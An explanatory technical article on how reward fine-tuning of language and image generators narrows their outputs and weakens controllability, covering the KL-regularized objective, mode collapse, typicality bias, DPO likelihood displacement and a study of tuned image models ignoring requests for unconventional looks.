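# How reward fine-tuning erodes controllability in generative models

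## What is reward fine-tuning, and what makes a model controllable?

Reward fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained generative model, one that writes text or draws pictures, to raise a score given to its outputs. The score may come from a network that predicts which output people would prefer, or from an automatic check, such as whether a picture contains the four cups the prompt asked for. Developers use reward fine-tuning because a model's pretraining data is only loosely related to what its users want. In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) give the example of a model that has learned to reproduce the full variety of images on the web when its developer wants attractive ones. Reward fine-tuning is now standard in building chat assistants, and image generators have their own versions of it.

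A higher average score does not show whether users can still control the model well enough to get something unusual, such as an ugly drawing or a reply in somebody else's voice. The answer depends partly on what the training changes in the model and partly on what "control" means.

### How the models generate

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A sampling program draws one, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the model defines a distribution over complete answers for any prompt. The same prompt can therefore produce different text on different runs.

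Pretraining fits these probabilities to a very large body of text, mostly from the web. The resulting base model continues documents and has no particular tendency to answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) prompts two models with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base model Llama 3.1 405B gives George W. Bush's name, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida and John McCain, along with scraps of web text. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, gives Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

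Post-training is all the training a model receives after pretraining. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference training and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks follow, and only these two count as reward fine-tuning. The difference between Llama's answer and Tülu's therefore reflects all the stages together, not just reward fine-tuning.

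Developers train diffusion image generators by adding random noise to real pictures and teaching a network to predict that noise, with the caption as an extra input. To generate a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step, using the network's prediction. Clark and colleagues use 50 steps. Most of these systems also use classifier-free guidance, which combines the network's predictions with and without the prompt to strengthen the prompt's effect.

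Many recent image generators use flow matching, a close relative. In the notation of Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, x₀ is a real picture, x₁ is noise, and the points between them lie on a straight line:

x_t = (1 − t) x₀ + t x₁

The network learns the velocity along this line, x₁ − x₀. Generation starts from noise at t = 1 and follows the learned velocity back to t = 0. The usual sampler adds no further randomness, so the prompt and the starting noise determine the picture. Users choose the starting noise by setting a number called the random seed.

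In image experiments, the base model is the pretrained image generator. Developers commonly fine-tune image models on curated, good-looking pictures before any reward training, as Clark and colleagues note, so the base model may already tend to produce conventionally beautiful images.

### Training a language model on a score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, took its standard form with OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022. Developers first train the base model on example answers until it follows instructions. Next, they have people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A separate network, the reward model, learns from these choices to score each answer. In the usual version, the predicted probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the reward model's score and σ is the logistic function, which converts any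 difference into a value between 0 and 1. If A scores one point higher than B, the predicted probability is about 73%. Finally, the language model writes answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores each complete answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

A program can replace the reward model when it can check the answer, as in mathematics or coding. Lambert treats training with such a program as a separate stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

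Direct preference optimization, or DPO, does without a separate reward model. Its data are pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and in many popular datasets another language model has made the choice. For each pair, training lowers this loss:

−log σ( β log[p(chosen) / p_ref(chosen)] − β log[p(rejected) / p_ref(rejected)] )

Here p is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and p_ref is the probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before training. The log-ratio of p to p_ref serves as the answer's score, and the loss falls when the preferred answer's score rises by more than the rejected one's. Standard DPO learns from a fixed set of answers, whereas RLHF keeps scoring new ones.

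### Training an image generator on a score

The scores for images are more varied. One score that Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) used in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* was simply file size after compression. They also used an aesthetic predictor trained on 176,000 human ratings, and they checked content by having a vision-language model describe the picture and a second program compare the description with the prompt. Liu and colleagues scored object counts by rule, as 1 minus the relative error, so a picture with three cups scores 0.75 if the prompt asked for four. They scored lettering by the number of character edits between the requested and the rendered text. They also trained on PickScore, a reward model fitted to people's choices between two images made from the same prompt.

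Policy-gradient methods treat generating an image as a sequence of decisions. In denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO), developed by Black and colleagues, each denoising step is one decision, and only the finished image receives a score. The sampler adds a little random noise at every step, which lets the algorithm compute each step's exact probability. Training then makes the steps that led to high scores more probable. The algorithm uses only the score's value, so the scoring function can be a black box.

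Flow models are harder to fine-tune this way because their usual sampler has no random steps to make more or less probable. Flow-GRPO replaces it with a random sampler that has, in theory, the same distribution of images at every point in time. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a general description of the rest of the loop, which is common to a family of methods. For each prompt, the model draws a group of images from different noise. The program scores them, subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Images that scored above the average become more likely and those below it less likely, with a limit on the size of each change.

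Reward-weighted regression stays closer to ordinary training. The model generates pictures, the program scores them, and the developer trains the model on its own pictures with the usual denoising loss, giving more weight to those that scored well. Black and colleagues describe one version in which the weight grows exponentially with the score and another that discards pictures scoring below a threshold. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (Passaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) builds on newer versions, in which the model keeps generating fresh pictures and the weight depends on how each compares with its group.

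Reward backpropagation requires a score that is a differentiable function of the picture, such as the aesthetic predictor or PickScore. The program can then work backwards from the score, through the picture and the denoising steps, to calculate how a small change in each model parameter would change the score. Clark and colleagues' method, DRaFT, has variants that need less computation because they go back through only the last step or last few steps. An earlier method, ReFL, stops sampling at a random late step and scores the network's estimate of the finished picture. According to *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), ReFL also keeps the original pretraining loss in its objective. Researchers have also adapted DPO to images, using pairs of pictures instead of pairs of answers.

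Any of these methods can change all of a model's weights, or can leave them frozen and train a small addition. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, does the latter. If a layer of the network turns an input x into W₀x, the adapted layer computes

h = W₀x + BAx

where A and B are narrow matrices and the only part that training changes. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, W₀ holds a million numbers, while A and B of width 8 hold 16,000 between them. Because everything new sits in BA, a user can multiply that term by a factor between 0 and 1 and so move between the original model and the tuned one, as Clark and colleagues do.

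### The shared objective

Most of these methods pursue some version of one goal, which is to raise the expected score without moving too far from the starting model:

maximize E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( p_θ(y|x) ‖ p_ref(y|x) )

In this formula, x is a prompt and y is an output the model generates for it. θ stands for the parameters that training adjusts, and p_θ(y|x) is the tuned model's distribution of outputs for that prompt. r(x, y) is the score, and E is its average over prompts and outputs. p_ref is the reference model's distribution. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log p_θ(y|x) − log p_ref(y|x) over outputs drawn from the tuned model. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. β sets how strongly the formula penalizes this difference.

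Suppose the reference model gives two outputs equally often, one scoring 1 and the other 0, and training raises the share of the first to 90%. The expected score rises by 0.4, and the divergence is about 0.37. With β at 0.1, the penalty is about 0.04, far less than the gain in score. With β at 2, the penalty is about 0.74, so the model does better under the formula if it doesn't change. The objective also has an exact solution, which is the natural starting point for explaining why tuned models produce a narrower range of outputs.

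The methods differ in how closely they follow the formula. RLHF usually includes the penalty, and DPO builds it into the loss through β and the reference model. Flow-GRPO has an explicit KL term. The basic objectives of DDPO and DRaFT contain only the expected score, which amounts to setting β to zero. Reward-weighted regression approximates the trade-off, though only loosely for diffusion models, because the denoising loss is not an exact probability. (Black and colleagues also use β in their weighting formula, but there it sets how steeply the weight rises with the score.) For images, even an explicit penalty is usually indirect because, as Passaro and colleagues point out, it compares the two models' velocities during sampling, which at best gives an upper bound on the divergence between their finished pictures.

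For language models, the reference model is usually the version that has already had supervised fine-tuning, so a strong penalty keeps the model close to that version rather than pulling it back towards the base model.

No term in the formula measures whether a user can still reach a particular output. The formula rewards following the prompt only through r(x, y), and only to the extent that the score depends on the prompt. PickScore depends on the prompt, but the aesthetic predictor scores only the image, so a beautiful image gets the same score whether or not the prompt asked for beauty.

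### Four things that people call control

Controllability is how reliably a user can move a model's output to a chosen, valid target through prompts, examples or settings. *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* (Vafa, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) splits the shortfall in what a user gets from a model into two parts. The producibility gap is how far the best output the model can produce falls short of the best output imaginable for that user. The steerability gap is how far the output the user gets falls short of the best the model can produce. Reward fine-tuning would widen the producibility gap if it left a model unable to produce crayon drawings, and the steerability gap if the model could still produce them but prompts no longer brought them out.

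Vafa and colleagues measure steerability by sampling an image from a model, asking people to reproduce it by prompting the same model, and having others rate how similar the two images are. They note that a model with only one possible output would be perfectly steerable by this measure. A study of what fine-tuning removes therefore has to take its target images from outside the tuned model, because sampling from that model would never produce the removed ones.

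*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso et al., 2026) borrows a stricter definition from control theory. An output value, such as a level of formality, is reachable from a given opening prompt if some further input produces it. The model is controllable over a set of values if all of them are reachable from every opening prompt. Since nobody can try every input, the paper estimates the reachable set by sampling and ignores values rarer than a chosen threshold. A possible output that almost never appears therefore counts as unreachable, which is also how a user would experience it. For ten levels, the paper's formula shows that 104 samples are enough to be 95% sure of seeing every level that occurs at least 5% of the time.

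In practice, "control" covers four properties that need separate tests.

| Property | What it asks | One way to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Obedience to an explicit request | Does the output have the feature that the prompt names? | Share of outputs that pass a check for that feature |
| Within-prompt diversity | How much do outputs differ when only the random seed changes? | Average dissimilarity between pairs of outputs |
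| Matching a requested distribution | Do many outputs together show the proportions that the prompt describes or its examples imply? | Distance between the model's proportions and the target's |
| Calibration | Does the model's confidence agree with how often it is right? | Accuracy among answers given with similar confidence |

Controllability is different from diversity. For example, two models might each generate 100 images from the prompt "a child's crayon drawing of a horse", using a different seed for each image. The first returns nearly identical crayon horses, all in profile and facing left. It has lost almost all its diversity, but every image matches the prompt, and if adding "facing right" turns the horse around, the user can still control the output. The second returns 100 distinct images, including photographs, oil paintings and bronze statues, but hardly any crayon drawings.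 It has kept its diversity but does not follow the prompt. Low diversity is not always a fault, since a detailed prompt should narrow the results.

Suppose an illustrator wants a hundred such horses, half facing each way. A model could draw a proper crayon horse every time and include both directions, yet still miss the requested split by drawing ninety facing left. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction for language models between covering the valid outputs and matching a target probability for each.

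A model may also have to infer the target from examples. Sorensen and colleagues define in-context steerability as a model's ability to override its own tendencies based on new information in the prompt, as when a user pastes in old emails and wants the next one in the same style. They distinguish this from using examples to bring out a skill the model already has, such as translation. A model could translate well after three examples but still write every user's emails in its own style.

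Unlike the other properties, calibration concerns what a model reports about its answer, but it belongs with control because people and software act on the reported confidence. (Cheng and colleagues use the same word for whether the output follows the control setting.) The model may write the confidence down, or a program may compute it from the probabilities of the answer's tokens. For example, a program that reads dates from invoices might accept any date with confidence above 90%, try again with a different prompt between 50% and 90%, and pass the rest to a clerk. The operator sets those thresholds to control how many errors to tolerate and how much work to send to the clerk. If the model reports 97% for nearly everything, right or wrong, moving the thresholds no longer separates good answers from bad ones. The model may still follow every instruction about which date to read and how to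 format it, but the operator can no longer use its confidence to decide when to accept an answer, retry or abstain.

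## Why does training on a reward narrow what a model produces?

Much of the narrowing comes from the objective itself. For any prompt, one distribution of outputs maximizes the expected score minus the KL penalty, and a short formula gives that distribution. It is often much narrower than the reference model's, though training only approximates it. The data used to build the reward and the training algorithms can narrow the model's outputs further.

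### The best possible distribution

Take a single prompt x. For every possible output y, multiply the reference model's probability by exp(r(x, y)/β). Then divide by the sum of all these products, Z(x), so that the results add up to 1:

p*(y|x) = p_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

To see that this is the optimum, solve the formula for the score, which gives r = β log p* − β log p_ref + β log Z. Put that into the objective for any candidate distribution q, and the terms in p_ref cancel:

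E_q[r] − β · KL(q ‖ p_ref) = β log Z − β · KL(q ‖ p*)

The first term on the right does not depend on q, and the KL term reaches its minimum of zero when q = p*, so q = p* maximizes the right-hand side. This well-known result has been proved and requires little more than a finite Z. Dymetman (2026) sets it out for language models in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, and *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) applies it to few-step generators.

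Statisticians call p* an exponential tilt of the reference distribution. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* describes p* as the result of a Bayesian update, in which the reference model supplies the prior and exp(r/β) acts as the evidence.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use the formula to compare two outputs for the same prompt. Z cancels, which leaves

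p*(y₁) / p*(y₂) = [p_ref(y₁) / p_ref(y₂)] · exp( (r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β )

A fixed difference in score therefore multiplies the odds between two outputs by an exponential factor. If the difference is 0.1 and β is 0.001, a value that GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, the odds in favor of the better-scoring output increase by a factor of about 10⁴³.

### A request for a rough style

Suppose a user asks an image generator for a rough pencil sketch. The reference model produces a sketch 80% of the time and a polished illustration the other 20%. For simplicity, assume the reward model gives every sketch the same score and every illustration a score 0.5 higher, even though the user asked for a sketch.

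Before training, the odds of getting a sketch are 4 to 1. At β = 0.1, the tilt multiplies them by e⁻⁵, or about 0.0067. The new odds are about 0.027 to 1, so the optimal model draws a sketch only about 2.6% of the time. Even if the reference model drew a sketch 99% of the time when asked, the optimal model would do so only about 40% of the time.

The same training can also improve control. If following the prompt counted for more in the score, so that the sketch came out 0.2 ahead, training would raise the share of outputs that follow the prompt from 80% to about 97%. Under the formula, training makes the model less likely to follow a request only when the reward model scores something else higher than what the user asked for.

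A stronger penalty reduces the damage. In the original example, sketches and illustrations become equally likely at β = 0.5/log 4, or about 0.36, and above that value sketches stay in the majority. GX-Chen and colleagues tested a prediction of this kind in a small simulation with two good outputs. One scored 0.75, and the other scored 1.0 but was less common in the reference model. According to the formula, the trained model should start to favor the higher-scoring output when β drops below about 0.13, and it did switch between 0.15 and 0.10.

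The right β is hard to choose in advance because its effect depends on the reference model. Dymetman calculates this for a pass/fail check that scores 1 or 0. To make 90% of outputs pass, a developer needs a β of about 0.23 if the reference model passes 10% of the time, but about 0.45 if it passes 50% of the time.

### When good outputs score the same

If two outputs have equal scores, the exponential factor is 1 and the ratio of their probabilities is the same as in the reference model. Suppose the prompt is "a horse", and the reference model produces photographs 57% of the time, woodcuts 3% of the time, and horses with the wrong number of legs the other 40%. An automatic check gives 1 to any horse with the right number of legs and 0 to the rest. As β approaches 0, the failures disappear and the outputs approach 95% photographs and 5% woodcuts, because the ratio of photographs to woodcuts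 is 19 to 1 at every value of β.

The same is true when a user explicitly asks for a woodcut. If the check only covers legs, a photograph scores as well as a woodcut, so training does not make the woodcut more likely relative to the photograph. Making the two equally common would require a bonus of β·log 19 for woodcuts. GX-Chen and colleagues base their remedy on such bonuses.

They call a distribution diverse if every high-scoring output has a high probability. The solution to the standard objective often isn't diverse, either because β is small and scores differ slightly, or because scores are equal and the reference model strongly favors one kind of output. They conclude that mode collapse, in which a generator concentrates its probability on a few kinds of output, can be the correct solution to the problem developers pose, even with perfect optimization and unlimited computing power.

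The mathematics is sound, but only unequal scores can remove variety that the reference model had. Equal scores preserve an existing imbalance, which explains why a rare style stays rare but not why a tuned model is narrower than the model it started from. In Dymetman's precise version of the ideal case, as β goes to zero, the optimum under a pass/fail reward approaches the "filtered model", which is the reference model with the failures removed and the proportions among the remaining outputs unchanged.

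Whether a KL penalty prevents mode collapse depends on what counts as collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalty prevents it, in the sense that every output the reference model can produce keeps some probability. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that the optimum can still put a probability arbitrarily close to 100% on a single strategy, if the gap between the best and second-best scores is large enough compared with β. Both results are true of the same formula. For example, a sketch with a probability of one in a billion satisfies the first guarantee, but a user will almost certainly never see it.

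### Does the direction of the penalty matter?

An older explanation for the narrowing relies on the asymmetry of KL divergence. Suppose someone fits a single bell curve q to a distribution p with two well-separated peaks, or modes. The reverse KL, KL(q ‖ p), heavily penalizes q for putting probability where p has almost none, so minimizing it makes the curve settle on one peak, which is called mode-seeking behavior. The forward KL, KL(p ‖ q), heavily penalizes q for missing places where p has probability, so minimizing it makes the curve spread across both peaks, which is called mass-covering behavior.

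The shape of the target distribution p* matters more than whether training minimizes the forward or reverse KL to it. Reward fine-tuning with the usual penalty minimizes the reverse KL, as the derivation above shows, and *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) still attributes the narrowing to that divergence's mode-seeking behavior. GX-Chen and colleagues object that a bell curve fitted to a target with two peaks picks one because it can't have two. A flexible enough model can match both peaks under either divergence.

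Reversing the penalty changes the target. If the objective subtracts β · KL(p_ref ‖ p_θ) instead of the usual term, GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimum (when the reference model can already produce the best-scoring outputs) is

p(y|x) = β · p_ref(y|x) / (Λ − r(x, y))

where Λ is a number above the highest score, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Applying both formulas to the request for a pencil sketch gives these rates of obedience:

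| β | Usual penalty (reverse KL) | Reversed penalty (forward KL) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 55% |
| 0.1 | 2.6% | 15% |
| 0.01 | less than 1 in 10²¹ | 1.6% |

When β is small, the forward penalty preserves more of the sketches than the reverse penalty does, though the user still loses most of them. When β is larger, it preserves slightly fewer. The comparison is rough because the same β doesn't impose the same strictness under both penalties. Outputs with the same score r still keep their ratio from the reference model, because they have the same denominator. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) proves that the forward-KL optimum is also the ordinary tilt for a different score, which ranks the outputs in the same order but widens the gaps between the highest scores.

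GX-Chen and colleagues also prove that, except in trivial cases, training with a forward-KL penalty is not equivalent to minimizing a forward KL to any fixed target. The bell-curve example therefore doesn't show that this kind of training is "mass-covering".

Dymetman defends a narrower version of the mode-seeking explanation, based on the limited flexibility of real models. He cites proofs that, for some simple checks, no standard token-by-token model can match the filtered model. A standard model can still easily repeat one valid answer. When β is small, any gain in the pass rate outweighs closeness to the reference model, so training pushes a limited model towards the few answers it can produce reliably.

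Dymetman's demonstration uses three-token sequences made from the tokens 0, 1 and 2. A sequence is valid if its first and last tokens match, as they do in nine of the 27 possible sequences. The model being trained chooses each token based only on the previous one, so it has no access to the first token when it generates the last. At β = 0.2 it puts 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, whereas the filtered model would give about 49% to the other six valid sequences. At β = 0.1 it puts 97% on 000 alone. Other models with the same limitation come much closer to the filtered model, but the objective doesn't select them. Dymetman also tried a model that could represent the filtered model exactly, and it still collapsed when β was very small, because the early steps of training led it towards a single answer.

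Dymetman describes the general argument as a qualitative prediction, not a formal guarantee. He favors minimizing the forward KL to the filtered model itself, not reversing the penalty, so GX-Chen and colleagues' result does not contradict him. They disagree mainly about how closely real models can match their targets, which a toy example with 27 sequences can't settle.

### Feedback from the model's own samples

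Some reward training has no KL penalty, including the basic versions of DDPO and DRaFT and some recent work on reasoning models. Without that penalty, the tilt no longer describes the optimum. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) prove in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that, with a pass/fail reward, every distribution that always passes earns the same expected reward. A model that always gives the same correct solution therefore scores as well as one that gives all correct solutions equally often, and the course of training determines which one results.

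Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyze that course for an idealized model that adjusts the probability of each outcome directly. Without a penalty, the odds between outcomes i and j change at the rate

d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

where a is an outcome's advantage, meaning its score minus the model's current average. Suppose photographs make up 60% of the output, woodcuts 10% and failures 30%, and both kinds of good image score 1. The average score is 0.7, so both have an advantage of 0.3. But the update term is 0.18 for photographs and 0.03 for woodcuts, and the ratio between them grows even though the score treats them as equals. The growth slows as failures disappear, because both advantages shrink towards zero.

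The equation is proved for this idealized case. Adding a KL penalty changes the objective, and when outputs have equal scores, the new optimum keeps them in the reference model's proportions. The proof therefore doesn't support the claim in Sinha and colleagues' abstract that collapse is inevitable whatever the regularization.

Lochab and colleagues add the effect of finite samples. Group-based training uses only the outputs that the model happens to draw. If the group size is eight and a style has a probability of 1%, it appears in only about 8% of groups. In the others it gets no reinforcement, and it loses probability as more common outputs gain. Once a style's probability falls far below one over the group size, it almost never appears in a group and is unlikely to recover. They confirmed each step in a small simulation with three correct outputs and no penalty. Even when all outputs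 started equally likely, chance gave one of the correct ones an early lead, which training amplified.

Something similar seems to happen in practice with a penalty. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a language model with 3 billion parameters to answer either "1" or "2", with equal reward for both, and tried several values of β. All but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving only one of the numbers, most often "1", which the base model already favored. At the optimum, every run would have kept the base model's proportions of the two numbers.

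Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails*, tracked an image model during Flow-GRPO training and found that its images became less varied, both in their pixels and in the features that the reward model computes. The sampler adds a fixed amount of noise whatever the network has learned, so the randomness of each denoising step stayed constant, and monitoring it alone would not have revealed the loss of variety.

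Tan and colleagues attribute the narrowing to mode-seeking. Their derivation also suggests a simpler explanation, that the effects of successive updates may accumulate, because each update moves the model towards a tilt of its own current distribution, not of the original one. If each update fully reached its target, and two kinds of picture always differed by 0.5 in advantage, ten updates would multiply the odds between them by e⁵, as much as the pencil sketch lost at β = 0.1. The experiment measures the drop in variety but doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

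Filtering a model's samples and training on those that pass can have a similar effect. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) tested repeated rounds of this process on artificial data with one uncommon component, favoring samples close to the filter's reference data. When the selected samples replaced the old data, the uncommon component disappeared completely at sample sizes of 100 and 300 and almost completely at 500. Its share fell less when the old data stayed in the training set.

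### What the score carries with it

The explanation so far takes the score as given. A reward model trained on human choices also reflects the tastes of the people who made them, and it usually gives the same prompt and output the same score for every user.

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer picture A to picture B and the reward model learns this perfectly. Under the logistic formula used in RLHF, A scores log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, higher than B. If the reference model draws A and B equally often, the optimum reproduces the 60% share when β, the weight of the penalty for departing from the reference model, is 1. At β = 0.1, A's share is 98%, and with no penalty it is 100%. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) starts from the no-penalty case and notes that a model trained this way would completely disregard minority opinions. This happens even when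 the reward model makes no mistakes. A user who wants B can still get it if the score depends strongly enough on the prompt, but a user who leaves the choice open will almost always get the majority's favorite.

Annotators may also prefer whatever is familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and connect it to findings in psychology that people tend to like text that is easy to process. They model the reward as

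r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log p_ref(y|x) + noise

where r_true is how good the answer really is and log p_ref, its log-probability under a base model, stands in for how typical it is. Putting this into the tilt, and leaving out the noise, gives

p*(y|x) ∝ p_ref(y|x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(x, y)/β)

If α is positive, the exponent on p_ref is greater than 1, so training amplifies the reference model's imbalance among equally good answers. If α equals β, the exponent is 2, and odds of 4 to 1 between two equally good jokes become 16 to 1.

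Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias on 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which annotators rated correctness and overall helpfulness separately. The two answers in each pair had the same correctness rating. Annotators tended to rate the more typical answer as more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 using probabilities from one base model and 0.65 using those from another (both ±0.07).

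The association is well measured, but its role as a main cause of mode collapse is less certain. An answer to which a base model assigns high probability may also be clearer or better organized, and matching answers on correctness doesn't remove those differences. The estimates use the average log-probability per token, while the tilt uses the probability of the whole answer, so 0.57 can't be substituted directly into the exponent. Collecting more data of the same kind would not help, according to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), since even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve the bias. The same paper found that the output of language models is sometimes more varied than the human text it should match, so narrowing is not universal.

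Reward models also make mistakes, and the tilt amplifies these as readily as real quality. If the score is true quality u plus an error e, the exponential factor is exp(u/β) · exp(e/β). If a reward model overrates glossy lighting by 0.2, the tilt multiplies the probability of a glossy picture relative to an equally good matte one by 7.4 at β = 0.1, and by 55 at β = 0.05. Reward over-optimization is training past the point where a higher score means a better output. Beyond that point, the score keeps rising while quality stalls or falls, and outputs with the overrated feature displace the others.

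The amplification follows from the formula, but only experiments can show when a particular model reaches that point. Sinha and colleagues accept that faulty rewards contribute to collapse, but argue that faulty rewards don't fully explain why it persists even under careful tuning.

### Where DPO moves the probability

Solving the tilt for r gives DPO's log-ratio score plus a Z term, which cancels when the loss compares two answers to the same prompt. The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so it can fall while both answers become less likely.

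Suppose the probability of the preferred answer falls from 20% to 10% and that of the rejected answer falls from 10% to 1%. The loss goes down because the rejected answer's probability has fallen to a tenth while the preferred answer's has only halved. Their combined probability has dropped by 19 percentage points, and nothing in the loss for this pair determines which other answers gain that probability.

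*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred answer's probability. In its simplest experiments, each model trained on a single prompt with one-word answers. When the preferred and rejected words were close in meaning, the words that gained the most probability were often the opposite of the preferred word. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the probabilities of both preferred and rejected answers fell sharply on test data too.

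Displacement has therefore been measured, though *Unintentional Unalignment* notes that it isn't always harmful. It also differs from the narrowing that the tilt predicts, because the lost probability could move to many outputs or to only a few. A user who wants one of the preferred answers may still lose some control, since training on examples of that answer can make the model less likely to produce it.

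## Do reward-tuned image models still draw unusual styles when asked?

Reward fine-tuning can make an image model ignore requests for an unusual look, but the effect varies widely between tuned models. The most direct evidence comes from Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026). In *Position: Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, they asked generators for pictures that most people would call bad because they were dim, blurry, clashing in color or unhappy in mood.

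### Three hundred requests for bad pictures

Guo and colleagues started with 300 captions from COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs. For each caption, they randomly picked two to four aesthetic dimensions, such as lighting, color or detail, from a list of twelve taken from VisionReward, a dataset whose guidelines for human raters describe what a poor picture looks like on each dimension. A language model then worked those descriptions into the caption, so a caption about a cat might become a request for a blurry, noisy and distorted picture of a cat.

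Ten generators each made one picture from every plain caption and another from its rewritten version. Guo and colleagues scored both pictures against the plain caption using HPSv3, a reward model trained on people's choices between images. A large drop in score means the rewritten caption moved the picture far from the conventional look. They also had a language model judge which picture better matched the rewritten caption. A request counted as fulfilled if the judge chose the picture made for it, even by a small margin, and a tie counted as a failure.

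| Model | Training | Change in HPSv3 score | Requests fulfilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flux Dev | Starting point for the next two | −3.17 | 56% |
| DanceFlux | Flux Dev, reward-tuned | −1.11 | 36% |
| PrefFlux | Flux Dev, reward-tuned on pairwise comparisons | −2.77 | 60% |
| Flux Krea | Preference-tuned from an earlier version of Flux | −4.37 | 78% |
| SDXL | Older open model | −4.04 | 72% |
| Playground v2.5 | Preference-tuned model in the SDXL family | −4.17 | 58% |
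| SD3.5M | Starting point for the next two | −5.18 | 71% |
| SD3.5M-GenEval | SD3.5M, rewarded for correct objects and counts | −4.93 | 72% |
| SD3.5M-PickScore | SD3.5M, rewarded by PickScore | −2.78 | 69% |
| Nano Banana | Google's commercial model | −9.35 | 99% |

DanceFlux shows the clearest loss of this ability. The rewritten prompts lowered its HPSv3 score by only about a third as much as they lowered Flux Dev's. DanceFlux failed on about 64% of the requests, but Flux Dev failed on 44%, so the extra training accounts for about 20 percentage points. DanceFlux also responded more weakly to the requests according to ratings from a separate judging model, which scored the pictures on the dimensions each request had altered.

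Training on PickScore had a more mixed effect. The change in HPSv3 score shrank by almost half, but the share of fulfilled requests barely moved, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.57). Both can happen because the judge only had to choose which picture fitted the request better, so a slightly darker picture would count as fulfilling a request for darkness just as a very dark one would. Users could therefore still get a more unconventional look from the PickScore-tuned model, but the same words would change the picture less.

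PrefFlux fulfilled slightly more requests than Flux Dev did. So of the three models tuned for general preference from a known starting point, only DanceFlux became much less obedient. (Rewarding SD3.5M for correct objects and counts made little difference either way.)

Playground v2.5 and SDXL are harder to compare. Playground fulfilled fewer requests, yet its HPSv3 score fell slightly further. Guo and colleagues attribute the larger drop to Playground's higher starting score. Its pictures from plain captions averaged about 11.3, compared with 8.5 for SDXL. Playground also differs from SDXL in more than its preference training, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of that training.

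### How far the comparison can be trusted

The study has only four pairs in which a tuned model and its direct starting point differ by one known training step, and these four share two starting points. Guo and colleagues describe Flux Krea as descending from an "unaligned" version called flux-dev-raw, which implies that Flux Dev had already gone through some alignment. If so, comparing Flux Dev with DanceFlux measures only the effect of additional training, and the full effect could be larger.

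The fulfillment rates also depend on the language model used as the judge. When Guo and colleagues gave GPT-5-Chat the same choices, its answers matched the judge's about 85% of the time, excluding ties. That much disagreement matters little for the gap between DanceFlux and Flux Dev, but it could easily hide or create differences of two to four points elsewhere in the table. On another measure, based on the image-text matching model BLIP, DanceFlux again did worse than Flux Dev (0.81 against 0.89), while SD3.5M-PickScore did as well as the model it was tuned from.

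HPSv3 has a different weakness as a measure of control. A fall in its score can show that a picture became less conventional, but not that it changed in the way the user wanted. A model that ruined every picture at random would also show a large fall.

The prompts are also unusual. A language model wrote them from a list of faults, and few illustrators would word a request that way or ask for warped objects, poor lighting and clashing colors all at once. Failing on such a prompt may be weak evidence about whether an image model can still draw a good woodcut.

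### Angry faces

In a simpler test, Guo and colleagues wrote face prompts that were neutral except for a single mention of an emotion, and used BLIP to score how well each picture showed that emotion.

| Requested emotion | Flux Dev | DanceFlux | PrefFlux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| Fearful | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| Sad | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Happy | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.54 |

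DanceFlux's happy faces improved, while all three negative emotions became weaker. A general decline in prompt following should have made the happy faces worse too. This result is more informative than the larger test because it links the failure to the content of the request. BLIP is imperfect at recognizing expressions, particularly fear, but it was far more reliable than the reward models on edited faces whose emotion was known. PrefFlux shows no similar pattern, so reward tuning doesn't always have this effect.

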